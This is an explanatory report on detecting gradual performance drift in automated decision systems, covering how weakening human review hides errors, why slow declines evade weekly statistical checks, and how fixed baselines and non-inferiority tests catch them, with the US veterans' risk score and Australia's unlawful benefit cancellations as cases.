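# Detecting gradual performance drift in automated decision systems when human review weakens

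## Drift, human review and the errors that neither reveals

An automated decision system is software that makes, or largely determines, decisions about individual cases, such as who receives a benefit, which card payment a bank blocks, or which patient a nurse should call first. A change over time in how well such a system performs is called drift, and a system can perform worse after a year in use than it did on its first day. Organisations commonly limit the damage by having staff review some or all of the system's decisions and correct the ones they recognise as wrong. The number of corrections depends on how well staff review the decisions as well as on how many errors the system makes, so it is a poor measure of the system's performance.

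An automated decision system need not involve artificial intelligence. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies the term to everything from fixed rules to advanced machine learning, so long as the software replaces or assists human judgment. Automation is full when the system decides alone and partial when it contributes something, such as a score or a recommendation, to an official's decision. In practice, partial automation can be close to full automation. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations to treat that system as if it ran on its own.

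### A risk score and a benefit penalty

The Care Assessment Needs (CAN) score of the US Veterans Health Administration comes from a statistical model fitted to health records from 2016. Every week the model estimates how likely each of more than five million veterans in primary care is to be admitted to hospital or die within 90 days, and ranks them from 0 to 99. Several of the agency's programmes treat a rank of 90 or above as high risk.

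Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, recalculated the scores for 2016 to 2020 with the original model and compared them with patient outcomes. Among patients the model rated as high risk, 18.3% were hospitalized or died in the first year of the comparison and 14.3% in the last. Between those years, false alarms rose from 8.17% to 8.57% of all patients, while missed cases fell from 1.94% to 1.54%. The total error rate was therefore 10.11% in both years, and monitoring it alone would not have detected the drift.

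Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework applies rules written by people. Job seekers who miss an obligation, such as an appointment, without a valid reason collect demerit points, and enough points put them in a penalty zone. In that zone, the first failure costs one week's payment, the second costs two weeks' and the third leads to cancellation. An official at Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, decides whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the official records no reasonable excuse, the software cancels the payment.

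Until April 2022 the law made cancellation compulsory at that point. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", which obliged officials to consider whether cancellation suited the person's circumstances. Nobody changed the software or the procedures. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that the cancellations continued, unlawfully, until July 2024 and affected 964 people. The agencies' own quality checks had not found the fault.

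### Where drift comes from

The inputs often change, so the system processes a different mix of cases from the one its developers had. Between 2016 and 2020, 19 of the CAN score's inputs shifted markedly, including office visits, hospital stays and telehealth use, and most of the change came with the pandemic. Statisticians call this covariate drift, a change in P(X), the distribution of the inputs X. It does no harm if the system performs as well on the new mix as on the old.

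The frequency of the outcome, P(Y), can also change. Among veterans, the rate of hospital admission or death within 90 days fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. The CAN threshold still flagged the top tenth of patients, and more of them were false alarms.

A change in the relation between inputs and right answers, P(Y|X), is harder to see. Suppose card fraudsters learn to imitate honest customers. A payment with the same recorded features as one from last year is now more likely to be fraudulent, even though the overall stream of payments looks the same. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, points out that no check of the inputs alone can detect this kind of drift, so detecting it requires the true outcomes.

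A system's performance can decline because the data it receives change, even when the world they describe does not. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four clinical AI systems with fixed models and decision thresholds in one large healthcare organisation. Declining performance was more closely associated with changes in which data arrived, and how late, than with changes in the patients. This is an association across only four systems, but there is a plausible mechanism. If a laboratory result that used to reach the model in an hour now takes a day, the model scores the patient without it. New diagnosis codes introduced during the pandemic also degraded models trained on the older codes, according to *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers*. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that a corrupted data feed and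 a real change in the world can look the same to someone who tracks only the error rate, although they need different repairs.

The system's owners can also cause drift by updating it. The Ombudsman reports that when the consultancy Deloitte reviewed the Australian benefit software in 2025, it found harm to job seekers from "unanticipated consequences of iterative system changes". The rules a system should follow can also change while the system stays the same. The day after the 2022 amendment, the software cancelled payments exactly as it had the day before, but the amendment had made this unlawful.

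Many writers use "drift" more narrowly. Stanford HAI's *What is Model Drift?* ties it to real-world data moving away from the training data, and *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* uses it only for changes in P(Y|X). Neither usage would cover the Australian case. The wide sense is more useful to someone who has to find out whether decisions have got worse, because it includes declines caused by the system, its inputs or the world.

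Any of these causes can act suddenly or slowly. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) defines a drift's width as the distance between the case at which it begins and the case at which it is complete. A sudden drift has a width of zero. In a gradual drift, the old and new patterns coexist for a time, and the new one takes a growing share of cases. Specialists distinguish this from incremental drift, in which a single pattern changes continuously with no distinct before and after, though everyday speech would call both gradual. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) adds recurrent drift, in which an old pattern returns after an interval. In health data, life expectancy rises slowly over decades, while deaths from an infectious disease can drop within months of a vaccination campaign. The CAN score's decline was mostly sudden. Kolla and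 colleagues found no significant drift between 2016 and 2018 and a clear loss once the pandemic began.

### Who checks, and when the right answer arrives

In the most demanding form of human review, a person approves every decision before it takes effect, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on a particular patient. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) call this real-time oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. Sampling takes less work because auditors examine only a portion of past decisions. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) gives 10% as an example of a sampling rate and recommends that the sample include both positive and negative outcomes. Such an audit can expose a fault and prevent later errors, but it comes too late for the people whose cases are already in the sample.

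Appeals are a lopsided source of evidence because the affected person starts them. An applicant has a reason to appeal a wrongly refused loan but not a wrongly approved one.

To know whether a decision was right, a reviewer or analyst needs a label, which is the confirmed right answer for the case. It comes from either the later outcome or careful expert judgement. Label delay is the time between a decision and when its label is known. For card fraud it is days or weeks, until customers report charges they did not make. For the CAN score it is at least 90 days, so Kolla and colleagues judged each December's scores by outcomes measured the following March. For insurance claims it can be years. Solozobov calls this interval the blind period, during which any measure of accuracy describes the system's past performance rather than its current performance.

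Another weakness of outcomes is that the system can influence them. If a high-risk score brings a patient extra care and that care prevents an admission, the correct warning is recorded as a false alarm. Some decisions also have no outcome that shows whether they were right. Nothing that happens to a job seeker after a cancellation will show whether it was lawful, so a competent person has to decide the case again.

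### What a count of corrections can and cannot tell

Let *e* be the error rate, the share of all the system's decisions that are wrong by the agreed standard. Let *r* be the review share, the share of decisions that a person looks at, and *d* the reviewer detection rate, the chance that a reviewer who looks at a wrong decision recognises it as wrong. A wrong decision gets caught only if someone looks at it and also sees the mistake, which happens with probability *r* × *d*. As shares of all decisions, then:

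caught errors = *e* × *r* × *d*

escaped errors = *e* × (1 − *r* × *d*)

An escaped error is a wrong decision that no reviewer corrects before it takes effect. The formulas assume that whether a case is reviewed does not depend on whether its decision is wrong, and that reviewers correct every error they recognise.

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) arrives at the same expression for escaped errors, using a model in which people check every AI draft, so *r* is 1. Detection in that model depends on how long the reviewer spends. If an error takes five minutes to find on average, a reviewer who spends about eight minutes on each draft finds 80% of the errors, and one who spends two and a half minutes finds 40%.

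*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), which simulates errors in the main US food benefit, also multiplies two chances, in this case the chance that the AI flags a payment error and the chance that a person then corrects it. Both start at 80%. When staff reviewed only the flagged cases, 17 jurisdictions could still reach the target for payment errors whichever chance was cut to 60%, as one would expect if only the product matters.

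Suppose a system makes 100,000 decisions a month and people review all of them. At first, 2% of the decisions are wrong and reviewers recognise 80% of the wrong ones. Later, the error rate doubles to 4% and the detection rate halves to 40%, perhaps because reviewers have come to trust the system. The first two rows of the table show the results for these two months, and the other two rows change the figures for the later month.

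| Situation | Errors made | Caught | Escaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 2%, *r* = 100%, *d* = 80% | 2,000 | 1,600 | 400 |
| *e* = 4%, *r* = 100%, *d* = 40% | 4,000 | 1,600 | 2,400 |
| *e* = 4%, *r* = 100%, *d* = 30% | 4,000 | 1,200 | 2,800 |
| *e* = 4%, *r* = 50%, *d* = 80% | 4,000 | 1,600 | 2,400 |

Reviewers catch 1,600 errors in both months, so a manager's chart of corrections shows a flat line. Meanwhile, the number of wrong decisions that reach people has risen sixfold, from 400 to 2,400. If detection slips a little further, to 30%, corrections fall by a quarter, which looks like an improvement, but escaped errors reach seven times their original number. A steady or falling count of overrides (system decisions that a reviewer replaces) therefore cannot by itself show that a system is sound. A rising count is also ambiguous, since it may only mean that reviewers have started to look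 harder.

The last row is less dangerous than it appears, because an organisation usually knows how many cases its staff reviewed and can calculate corrections per reviewed case. That rate has doubled, from 1.6% to 3.2%, so the decline is visible. The logs don't show the detection rate, because reviewers can't record errors they didn't notice.

If every correction was justified, 1,600 corrections in 100,000 decisions mean that the system made at least 1,600 errors, but they don't give a useful upper limit on the number of errors.

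Even the floor should be interpreted with caution, because overrides are not the same as caught errors. Reviewers sometimes replace a right decision with a wrong one. If they did so with just 1% of the right decisions in the first month, that would add 980 overrides to the 1,600 genuine catches. Reviewers can also recognise an error without overriding it, which leaves the error unrecorded. The EDPS observes that operators may let a decision stand because they fear the consequences if the system proves correct.

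The assumption about which cases people review often fails in practice, because many organisations send reviewers the cases the system is least certain about. Suppose these are 20% of all cases and contain 60% of the errors. The formula should then use 60%, the share of *wrong* decisions that someone reviews. Reviewing these cases catches more errors than reviewing a random 20% would, as long as the errors stay concentrated there. If drift produces new errors in cases the system is confident about, the 60% falls, even though the review share in the logs stays at 20% and the reviewers work as carefully as before.

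The Australian cancellations are an extreme instance of the same arithmetic. An official had considered each person's excuse before the payment stopped, so on paper the review share was close to 100%. But the officials did not ask whether cancellation was appropriate, so the detection rate for that fault was in effect zero, and their reviews would have produced no corrections of it however common it was. Distinguishing a sound system from an unwatched one requires evidence about *e* or *d* from outside the reviewers' ordinary corrections, such as an independent second review of a random sample of decisions.

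## Why a slow decline is harder to see than a sudden failure

A slow decline can go unnoticed for months even when independent reviewers check a random sample of decisions to estimate the true error rate and make no mistakes. The error rate in the sample varies by chance from week to week, and a slow decline changes the true rate by much less than this variation in any one week. A sudden failure that ends at the same error rate usually stands out in its first week.

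### Losing 0.05 points a week

Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions a week. Auditors re-examine a random 1,000 of them and always reach the right answer. The error rate has long been 2%, but it starts to rise by 0.05 percentage points a week and reaches 4.6% in week 52. Over the year the system makes 6,890 more wrong decisions than it would have made at 2%.

At an error rate of 2%, the auditors find an average of 20 errors in each weekly sample of 1,000. The count typically varies around that average by four or five errors through chance alone, which corresponds to a standard error of √(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000), or 0.44 percentage points.

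When a manager compares one week's result with the previous week's, both results vary, so the standard error of the difference is √2 times that of a single week, or 0.63 points. The real weekly change is 0.05 points, about 0.08 standard errors. A test set to give a false alarm in 5% of stable weeks would give an alarm in about 6% of weeks during the decline, so its power, the chance of detecting a real change, is barely higher than its false alarm rate.

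Even if the auditors checked all 10,000 decisions, the weekly change would be only 0.25 standard errors. For an 80% chance of detecting it, they would need to check about 970,000 decisions a week. The required sample grows with the inverse square of the change, so halving the change quadruples the sample. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023) point out in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* that the number of samples needed grows without limit as the difference shrinks.

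The manager does better by comparing every week with the original 2%. Suppose the rule is to raise an alarm when the audited rate is more than three standard errors above 2%, which puts the alarm line at about 3.3%. In a normal approximation that keeps the standard error at 0.44 points, the median first alarm comes in week 17, after about 765 extra wrong decisions. (An exact binomial calculation brings it forward by about a week.)

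Now suppose the error rate jumps from 2% to 4.6% overnight. The auditors should find about 46 errors in the first week's sample, and there is about a 97% chance that the result crosses the line. By then the system has made about 260 extra wrong decisions, a third as many as in the slow decline, even though its error rate is much higher.

### Moving baselines

Many monitoring methods compare the present with the recent past. *FluBreaks* describes a simple example from disease surveillance, the C1 method, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used to spot outbreaks. C1 compares each week's cases with the average of the previous four weeks, a moving baseline that shifts forward every week.

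In the running example, a four-week average lags the current week by two and a half weeks, so the expected gap between the two is 2.5 × 0.05, or 0.125 points. The gap is the same in week 10 as in week 50, when the error rate has more than doubled. Waiting longer doesn't help, because the baseline deteriorates at the same speed as the system.

| What each week's audit is compared with | Expected gap | Gap in standard errors |
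|---|---|---|
| The previous week | 0.05 points, every week | 0.08 |
| The average of the previous four weeks | 0.125 points, every week | 0.25 |
| A four-week average that ends four weeks earlier | 0.325 points, every week | 0.66 |
| The fixed 2%, in week 17 | 0.85 points | 1.9 |
| The fixed 2%, in week 52 | 2.6 points | 5.9 |

(The last column uses the standard error at a 2% error rate. The gaps in the second and third rows apply once the whole baseline lies within the decline.)

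The idea in the third row also comes from disease surveillance. *Evaluation of the application of sequence data to the identification of outbreaks*, a study of a viral disease of pigs, tested a "guard band", four weeks left out between the baseline and the weeks under test so that the start of an outbreak could not contaminate the baseline. A guard band helps detect a problem that develops within weeks, but when a decline lasts a year, it only makes the constant gap somewhat larger.

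Moving baselines are popular in outbreak detection because outbreaks grow fast and, as *FluBreaks* notes, a short baseline protects the method from seasonal changes. But a short baseline absorbs a slow trend just as it absorbs the seasons. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), on detecting drift in e-commerce data, uses both moving and fixed baselines. One version compares neighbouring windows of data. The other compares each new batch with a fixed set from before the drift, and only this version keeps a record of how things were at the start.

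Window length also matters. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* says that small windows suit sudden drift but can miss gradual change. In the running example, comparing weeks 14 to 26 with weeks 1 to 13 gives a gap of 0.65 points, more than three standard errors. A moving baseline can therefore reveal a slow decline if its windows are long enough, though in this case doing so takes half a year. JMP's *CUSUM and EWMA Control Charts* explains that charts that add up evidence from past weeks suit small shifts and trends better than charts that use only the latest result.

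An organisation can have a moving baseline without choosing one. This happens when its monthly report shows only the change since last month, or when it tests each software update only against the version it replaces. Each update in a series can then perform slightly worse than the one before, and no single test will show the total decline.

### Averages and seasons

A large decline that affects few people may not be visible in the overall error rate. Suppose that 5% of the cases in the running example come from one group, and that the group's error rate rises from 2% to 12% while everyone else's stays at 2%. The overall rate rises to 2.5%. The error rate in the weekly audit would cross the 3.3% line in only about one week in twenty. But the weekly sample contains about 50 cases from the group, and the errors among them would rise from one to six on average. Someone who looked at the group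 separately would easily see that increase.

A small difference in overall accuracy can conceal serious harm to a subgroup. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model for predicting hospital readmissions that is 85% accurate in one hospital and 83% accurate in another, an overall difference that may not matter clinically. Checking every subgroup raises the risk of false alarms, since twenty groups provide twenty chances of one each week. Singh and colleagues therefore ask an expert to decide in advance how small a group and how small a loss are worth testing for. Detecting gradual decline within patient subgroups from limited data remains an open challenge, according to *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025).

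There is some evidence on how often averages hide a decline within a subgroup. Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023), in *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, examined 1,010 prediction tasks, each covering one medical outcome in one year between 2015 and 2020. They counted a task as shifted if a model trained on that year's data clearly outperformed the previous year's model on the same new patients. For the population as a whole, 9.7% of tasks had shifted, while 93.0% had shifted for at least one subgroup. The second figure needs care because a hospital could not always have identified those subgroups in advance. An algorithm searched for the patients on whom the older model did worst, and it could use the outcome itself to define the group.

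Seasonal change can also mask a trend. Suppose the error rate in the running example swings half a point above and below its trend each year. In the 26 weeks from the seasonal peak to the trough, the seasonal change lowers the rate by 1.0 point while the decline in performance raises it by 1.3 points. The observed rate rises by 0.3 points, less than one standard error of a single week's audit. In the following half-year, both the seasonal change and the decline raise the rate, and a manager may attribute the whole rise to the season.

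*Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) reports yearly cycles in the errors of models that predicted flight delays and hospital waits, although the original data had shown no sign of seasonality. Comparing each week with the same week a year earlier removes a regular yearly cycle, but it requires a full year of earlier audits. It is also slow to reveal a decline. In week 17 of the decline, the gap from the year before is still only 0.85 points, and the comparison includes chance error from both weeks.

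A change in how hard the cases are can also mislead. Ji and colleagues tried the simpler method of checking whether a model's performance fell from one year to the next. It flagged 72 tasks, of which 35 did not count as shifts by their definition, and missed 61 of the 98 that did. For colonoscopies, the 2019 model scored better in 2020 than in 2019, so its score alone would have suggested improvement, but a model trained on 2020 data did much better still.

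### Why people let it pass

The first alarm is easy to dismiss. In week 17 of the running example, the true error rate is 2.85%, which is still below the alarm line, so the sample crossed the line partly by chance. The next week's sample has about a four in five chance of falling back below it, which would make the alarm look false. Suppose the manager concludes that the line was too strict, takes 2.85% as the new normal and draws a new line three standard errors above that, at 4.4%. The true error rate reaches the old line in week 27 but doesn't reach the new one until week 49. Each reset may look reasonable, since alarms over trivial changes wear people out, but repeated resets let the baseline rise with the error rate.

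Investigators can usually also put a date on a sudden failure. In *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records*, a model trained on patients up to the end of 2013 slowly became worse at predicting heart failure and stroke, then lost accuracy rapidly between October and December 2015. American hospitals had just switched to a new set of diagnosis codes, which was an obvious possible cause of the rapid fall. The slow decline had no such date to investigate. According to *A Survey on Concept Drift in Process Mining* (2021), gradual drift is harder to detect because it has no specific starting point.

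Incident reports don't reveal a slow decline well. Jabin (2026) argues in *Why digital health fails silently* that clinicians routinely work around faults in their software, which keeps care going but hides the faults from the organisation. Reports often capture only the moment when a workaround fails. This theory draws on earlier studies of incidents and doesn't measure how many faults go unreported, but it suggests why a system can get worse for a long time without producing a reportable event.

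Staff may also come to accept recent performance as the proper standard. Someone who joins the audit team in week 30, when the error rate is 3.5%, learns to see that rate as normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called a similar process "normalisation of deviance" in her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986. Engineers knew that hot gas was eroding the O-rings, the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. *Out of this world*, an article on safety in surgery, recounts that they accepted the erosion because nothing had yet gone wrong as a result.

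Later research describes the process in other workplaces. In interviews for *What counts as a voiceable concern in decisions about speaking out*, a hospital staff member recalled a clinician who had found the hospital's rules for obtaining blood oddly loose when he arrived. The clinician said that after a while "you just accept" that this is how it works. In *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*, Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023) link the phenomenon to production pressure, workplace culture and a lack of negative consequences, and call their framework preliminary.

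This evidence has a selection bias because researchers often start from a disaster and work backwards. *Sailing Too Close to the Wind?* observes that investigators of major accidents always seem to find early warning signs. Organisations that tolerated similar signs and had no accident are studied less, so nobody knows how often normalisation leads to harm.

Gino and Bazerman (2009) reported in *When misconduct goes unnoticed* that people acting as watchdogs in four laboratory studies criticised cheating less when it grew gradually than when it appeared at once. However, the paper is among those covered by Many Co-Authors, a project in which Francesca Gino's co-authors set out where the data in their joint work came from, so its results should carry little weight here. None of this research followed staff who monitor an automated system. It is plausible that they get used to a rising error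 rate, but this is an inference from hospitals and shuttle launches.

### How common gradual decline is

In the same 2022 study, Vela and colleagues made an early attempt to measure how models age. They paired four standard types of model with each of 32 datasets, for 128 combinations. In each simulated deployment, they trained a model on one year of data and tested it at a randomly chosen later time without retraining. They then compared its mean squared error at that time with its error just after training. Performance degraded in 91% of the combinations.

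The figure comes from simulated models that nobody maintained, so it is not the share of deployed systems that fail. The models also predicted quantities, such as tomorrow's temperature, instead of making decisions about people. Of the 32 datasets, 26 concerned either flight delays at American airports or the share prices of large companies, so the figure mainly reflects those two problems. But the researchers deliberately chose datasets without abrupt changes, which makes the result more relevant to slow decline.

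Some models for patient traffic and weather stayed accurate for several years. On one weather dataset, a neural network worked well for a year and then got sharply worse, while a simple linear model trained on the same data remained accurate. In other cases the typical error hardly changed but the gap between the best and worst results widened, another decline that an average would miss.

Later work confirms that some models decline steadily. Most of it measures how well a model ranks cases by AUC, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is guesswork. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) reports that the AUC of a classifier of Stack Exchange questions fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45 in 52 weeks without retraining, and that retraining it every quarter restored much of the loss. *Validation of risk prediction models applied to longitudinal electronic health record data* found that every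 cardiovascular model it tested ranked patients less well the further in time their records were from the reference period.

Models decline at very different speeds, depending on how they were built and what they predict. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) compared five ways of building models of suicide risk. With two of the methods, eight-year-old models had an AUC more than 17% lower than that of a model trained in the current year. With the two most stable methods, the loss was only 5% to 8%, though one of these had started with a lower AUC and so had less room to fall. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* found that the passage of time affected sepsis predictions more than the other clinical predictions it covered.

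Other results suggest that decay is not universal. Fewer than a tenth of Ji and colleagues' tasks shifted across the whole population from one year to the next, and 62 of those 98 shifts occurred in 2020, the first year of the pandemic. Most of the earlier shifts involved laboratory results, some of them because laboratories had changed how they recorded a test. Similarly, the veterans' risk score showed no significant drift until the pandemic. Comparing only the first and last years of such a series could easily make one sudden fall look like a gradual decline.

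A system can also look stable on one measure but not on another. In *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, Ma, Jia and Zhang applied a screening score for suicide attempts to successive national surveys of adolescents. The score continued to rank adolescents about equally well, but its calibration, meaning how closely its predicted probabilities matched the actual rate of attempts, did not hold. An organisation that used the score only to rank people might not have noticed any loss, while one that acted whenever the predicted risk passed 10% would have begun to act on the wrong number of people.

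Some systems stay stable, at least while they are monitored. In *A Machine Learning Approach for Estimating Person Counts Using Anonymous WiFi Data*, a model that estimated the number of people in a university library showed no upward trend in error over four months of testing. That is a short test, though, because in the running example a fixed baseline takes about that long to have an even chance of raising an alarm. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a review of clinical prediction models, found one model whose calibration held for about three years. It found few studies that followed a model for more than 12 months, and in those, worsening calibration over one to three years appeared common.

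## Setting a fixed standard and testing every update against it

A comparison with a fixed starting point can reveal a slow decline that week-to-week comparisons miss, but only if the starting point was recorded properly. Besides an accuracy figure, such as 98%, the record should state which decisions count as wrong, how serious each kind of error is, how much loss is acceptable and which law or policy the decisions must follow. It should also preserve the original version of the system and a set of cases for testing later versions.

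### What to write down before monitoring starts

A decision can be wrong because of its result or because of the process behind it. A lender may only want to know whether the borrower repaid. A benefits agency also has to know whether an official considered everything the law requires, since cancelling a benefit can be unlawful even if a proper procedure would have led to the same result. If the agency doesn't specify which kinds of error count, two careful auditors can report very different error rates for the same decisions.

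A fixed standard also needs a weight for each type of error. For the veterans' risk score, the total error rate was the same in the first and last years, but false alarms had risen and missed cases had fallen. If a missed case counts ten times as much as a false alarm, the weighted total of errors fell by 13%. If a false alarm counts twice as much as a missed case, the total rose by 2%. Someone who picks the weights after seeing the results can therefore present the same record as an improvement or a decline.

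The organisation should also choose in advance which groups and types of decision to measure separately, since checking many of them raises the risk of false alarms. The list should include rare decisions with serious consequences, because random samples often contain none. If one decision in 1,000 stops someone's income, more than a third of random samples of 1,000 will include no such decision.

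A non-inferiority test passes a new version only if the evidence rules out a loss as large as the non-inferiority margin, a term from drug trials for the largest loss the test will tolerate. A weaker rule accepts any version that is not significantly worse than the old one. Under that rule, even a much worse version can pass if the test set is small.

Suppose both versions decide the same 500 test cases, and on 3% of them one version is right and the other wrong. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is about √(0.03 / 500), or 0.77 percentage points. If the margin is one point and the accepted risk of passing a version that is one point worse is 5%, the new version must score about 0.27 points *better* than the old one to pass the non-inferiority test. Under the weaker rule, it can score up to 1.27 points worse and still pass. A version that is truly one point worse passes the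 non-inferiority test 5% of the time and passes under the weaker rule 64% of the time.

The strict test often fails good versions unless the test set is large. Testers need about 7,400 cases to give a version that is really half a point worse an 80% chance of passing. If they tested each version on its own random sample instead of the same cases, they would need about 24,600 cases per version (for systems about 95% accurate), because chance differences between the samples would add uncertainty. This is a strong reason to store test cases and reuse them.

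The stored baseline should include the software version, its settings and decision thresholds, the definitions of its inputs, its measured performance with a margin of error, and both its answer and the correct answer for every test case. The organisation should also keep the old version in working order, because it will have to run the old and new versions on the same cases if it later wants to separate the effect of its updates from the effect of changes in the cases it handles.

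Finally, the record should identify the law or policy behind each right answer, the date of that text, and the person who must check the answers when the text changes. The right answers have to come from the law itself, because if testers copy them from the system's existing decisions, the system will pass even if those decisions are unlawful.

### A system tested against an old law

This is close to what happened with Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, whose software went on cancelling payments automatically after an amendment in April 2022 had given officials a choice. The agencies did not carry out the amendment because they believed it required no action.

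The Commonwealth Ombudsman traced this belief to the drafting of the bill. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, which is responsible for the framework's policy and software, wanted the new wording to support existing practice. Its policy staff thought its lawyers understood how the automation worked, while the lawyers thought the policy staff understood what the new wording implied. In April 2021 Services Australia, whose officials make the penalty decisions, asked what removing "must" would change and called a meeting about its questions "critically important". The department replied that it expected no change to any process, and Services Australia raised no further concerns.

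| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 April 2022 | The amendment takes effect, and the automatic cancellations continue |
| September 2023 | Outside lawyers advising the department on another matter raise the problem |
| March 2024 | The department receives draft legal advice |
| 4 July 2024 | The department's secretary pauses the cancellations without a public announcement |
| September 2024 | The lawyers complete their advice |
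| November 2024 | The department informs the Ombudsman's office |
| 26 February 2025 | The secretary announces the pause publicly |

The problem went unnoticed for 17 months, and payment cancellations continued for almost ten months after the department learned of it. The department took nearly six weeks to request formal advice. The Ombudsman was unsure whether the department should have stopped the cancellations in September 2023, but concluded that it knew enough to act without delay once it had the draft advice in March 2024.

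This was an unnoticed mismatch between the software and the current law, not a gradual decline. Because the software's behaviour never changed, no statistical test of cancellations, overrides or processing times could have found the fault, so someone had to compare the software with the law.

In its guidance on automated decisions, the Ombudsman tells agencies to begin testing from the legislation and to test again whenever they modify the system. Neither the department's quality checks nor Services Australia's did this. Before each software release, the department tested whether the system followed its "business rules", the agency's own account of what the software should do, but the Ombudsman could not establish that anyone tested those rules against the legislation. Services Australia asked its checkers whether the law supported individual decisions, but it assumed that automatic cancellation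 was lawful, so the checkers had no reason to report it.

The cancellations would also have been hard to find in a general audit because they were so rare. Deloitte's *Statement of Assurance* (2025), a review of the framework commissioned by the department, reports that in the last quarter of 2024 about 195,000 people had payments suspended and 193,000 received demerit points. The unlawful cancellations had averaged about 110 a quarter. A random sample of 1,000 decisions from all three types would have had only about a one in four chance of including a cancellation.

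The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), a second report on the case, counts 985 unlawful decisions affecting 964 people. Another 45 people lost payments after the July 2024 pause, under a different provision that the department had not yet paused. Information Age adds the 45 to the 964 to reach 1,009. Some press reports give a much larger number. IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands*, for example, gives 9,642, evidently because the footnote number 2 after "964" in the Ombudsman's first report was read as a digit.

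The second report also shows that the number of wrong decisions depends on how "wrong" is defined. All 985 decisions were wrong in that they did not follow lawful procedure. The department chose to compensate only people who would have kept their payments if an official had used the discretion lawfully, and by December 2025 it had recommended immediate compensation in 651 cases. By that narrower definition, about two thirds of the decisions were wrong, as far as the department could judge from old records. The Ombudsman found this approach to compensation neither fair nor reasonable, partly because it left job seekers to find evidence of their circumstances, in some cases more than three years later.

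First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, compared with an average of 16% of people using the employment service. The fault applied to everyone whose payment was cancelled, but a breakdown by group would have shown this disparity.

Later reviews found more decisions that did not match the law. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations has identified 8,659 possibly invalid decisions since 8 April 2022, which penalised 8,546 people for leaving or losing a job. Another fault affected people with suspended payments, who have four weeks to reconnect with employment services before they face cancellation. The software counted the four weeks from the wrong notice, which gave people two days less to reconnect. According to the department's *Payment cancellation decisions for not meeting a ‘reconnection requirement’ within 4 weeks*, the fault dated from a change in December 2020,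 and staff discovered it in September 2024 while changing the system again. A stored test case in which a person reconnects on the last permitted day could have exposed the fault before release.

The department restarted these reconnection cancellations on 26 October 2026 after correcting the software, despite objections from welfare groups (The Point, *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards*, 2026). The cancellations for persistent failures, the subject of the Ombudsman's first report, remain paused. Simon Duggan, the department's secretary, wrote in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* in August 2026 that he expected them to resume in early 2027 with more human decision-making. He also required both the software and the decision process to operate lawfully before any paused provision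 restarts. The 2022 act had required the department to adopt digital protections for job seekers, but these were still in draft when it consulted the public on them in September 2026, according to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations.

### Small losses that add up

Even when the standard is right, a series of updates can gradually move a system away from it. Suppose a system is 95% accurate, the margin allows a loss of up to one percentage point, and each of twelve releases loses half a point. Every release passes when compared with the one before it, yet accuracy falls to 89%. If each release is compared with the original system instead, the third is the first to fail, because accuracy has by then dropped 1.5 points.

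Drug researchers call this problem bio-creep. In a non-inferiority trial, a new drug can pass even if it is slightly worse than the drug it is compared with. If each new drug then becomes the comparator for the next trial, the approved drugs can get steadily worse even though each one passed.

In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed letting makers of medical software release updates without a new review each time, if they followed a plan agreed in advance. The proposal did not specify what rules such a plan should use for accepting updates. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) compared several possible rules in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*.

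All of their rules use the same basic test. It compares a candidate version *f′* with a reference version *f* on several measures of performance, each with its own margin ε. The candidate is acceptable if, for every measure *m*,

*m*(*f′*) ≥ *m*(*f*) − ε

and if *m*(*f′*) > *m*(*f*) for at least one measure. In other words, the candidate may lose a little on some measures as long as it gains on another. In the simulations, the measures were sensitivity, the share of people with a condition whom the software correctly flags, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the software correctly clears. Developers can also include accuracy within particular groups of patients, so that each group is guaranteed a minimum.

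It is sensible to allow some trade between the measures, since a version that misses slightly more cases but raises far fewer false alarms may be better overall. But a developer can make such trades again and again. The approval policies differ mainly in which earlier versions a candidate has to be compared with:

- Reset compares the candidate with the most recently approved version.
- Baseline compares it with the first version.
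- BAC, for "bad approval count", compares it with every version approved so far.
- BABR, for "bad approval and benchmark ratios", makes the same comparisons as BAC but tests less strictly after proven improvements.

Reset and Baseline run each test at the 5% level, which allows a 5% chance of approving an unacceptable candidate. This risk accumulates across tests, so if a developer submits 15 unacceptable candidates and each has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 54% chance that at least one is approved.

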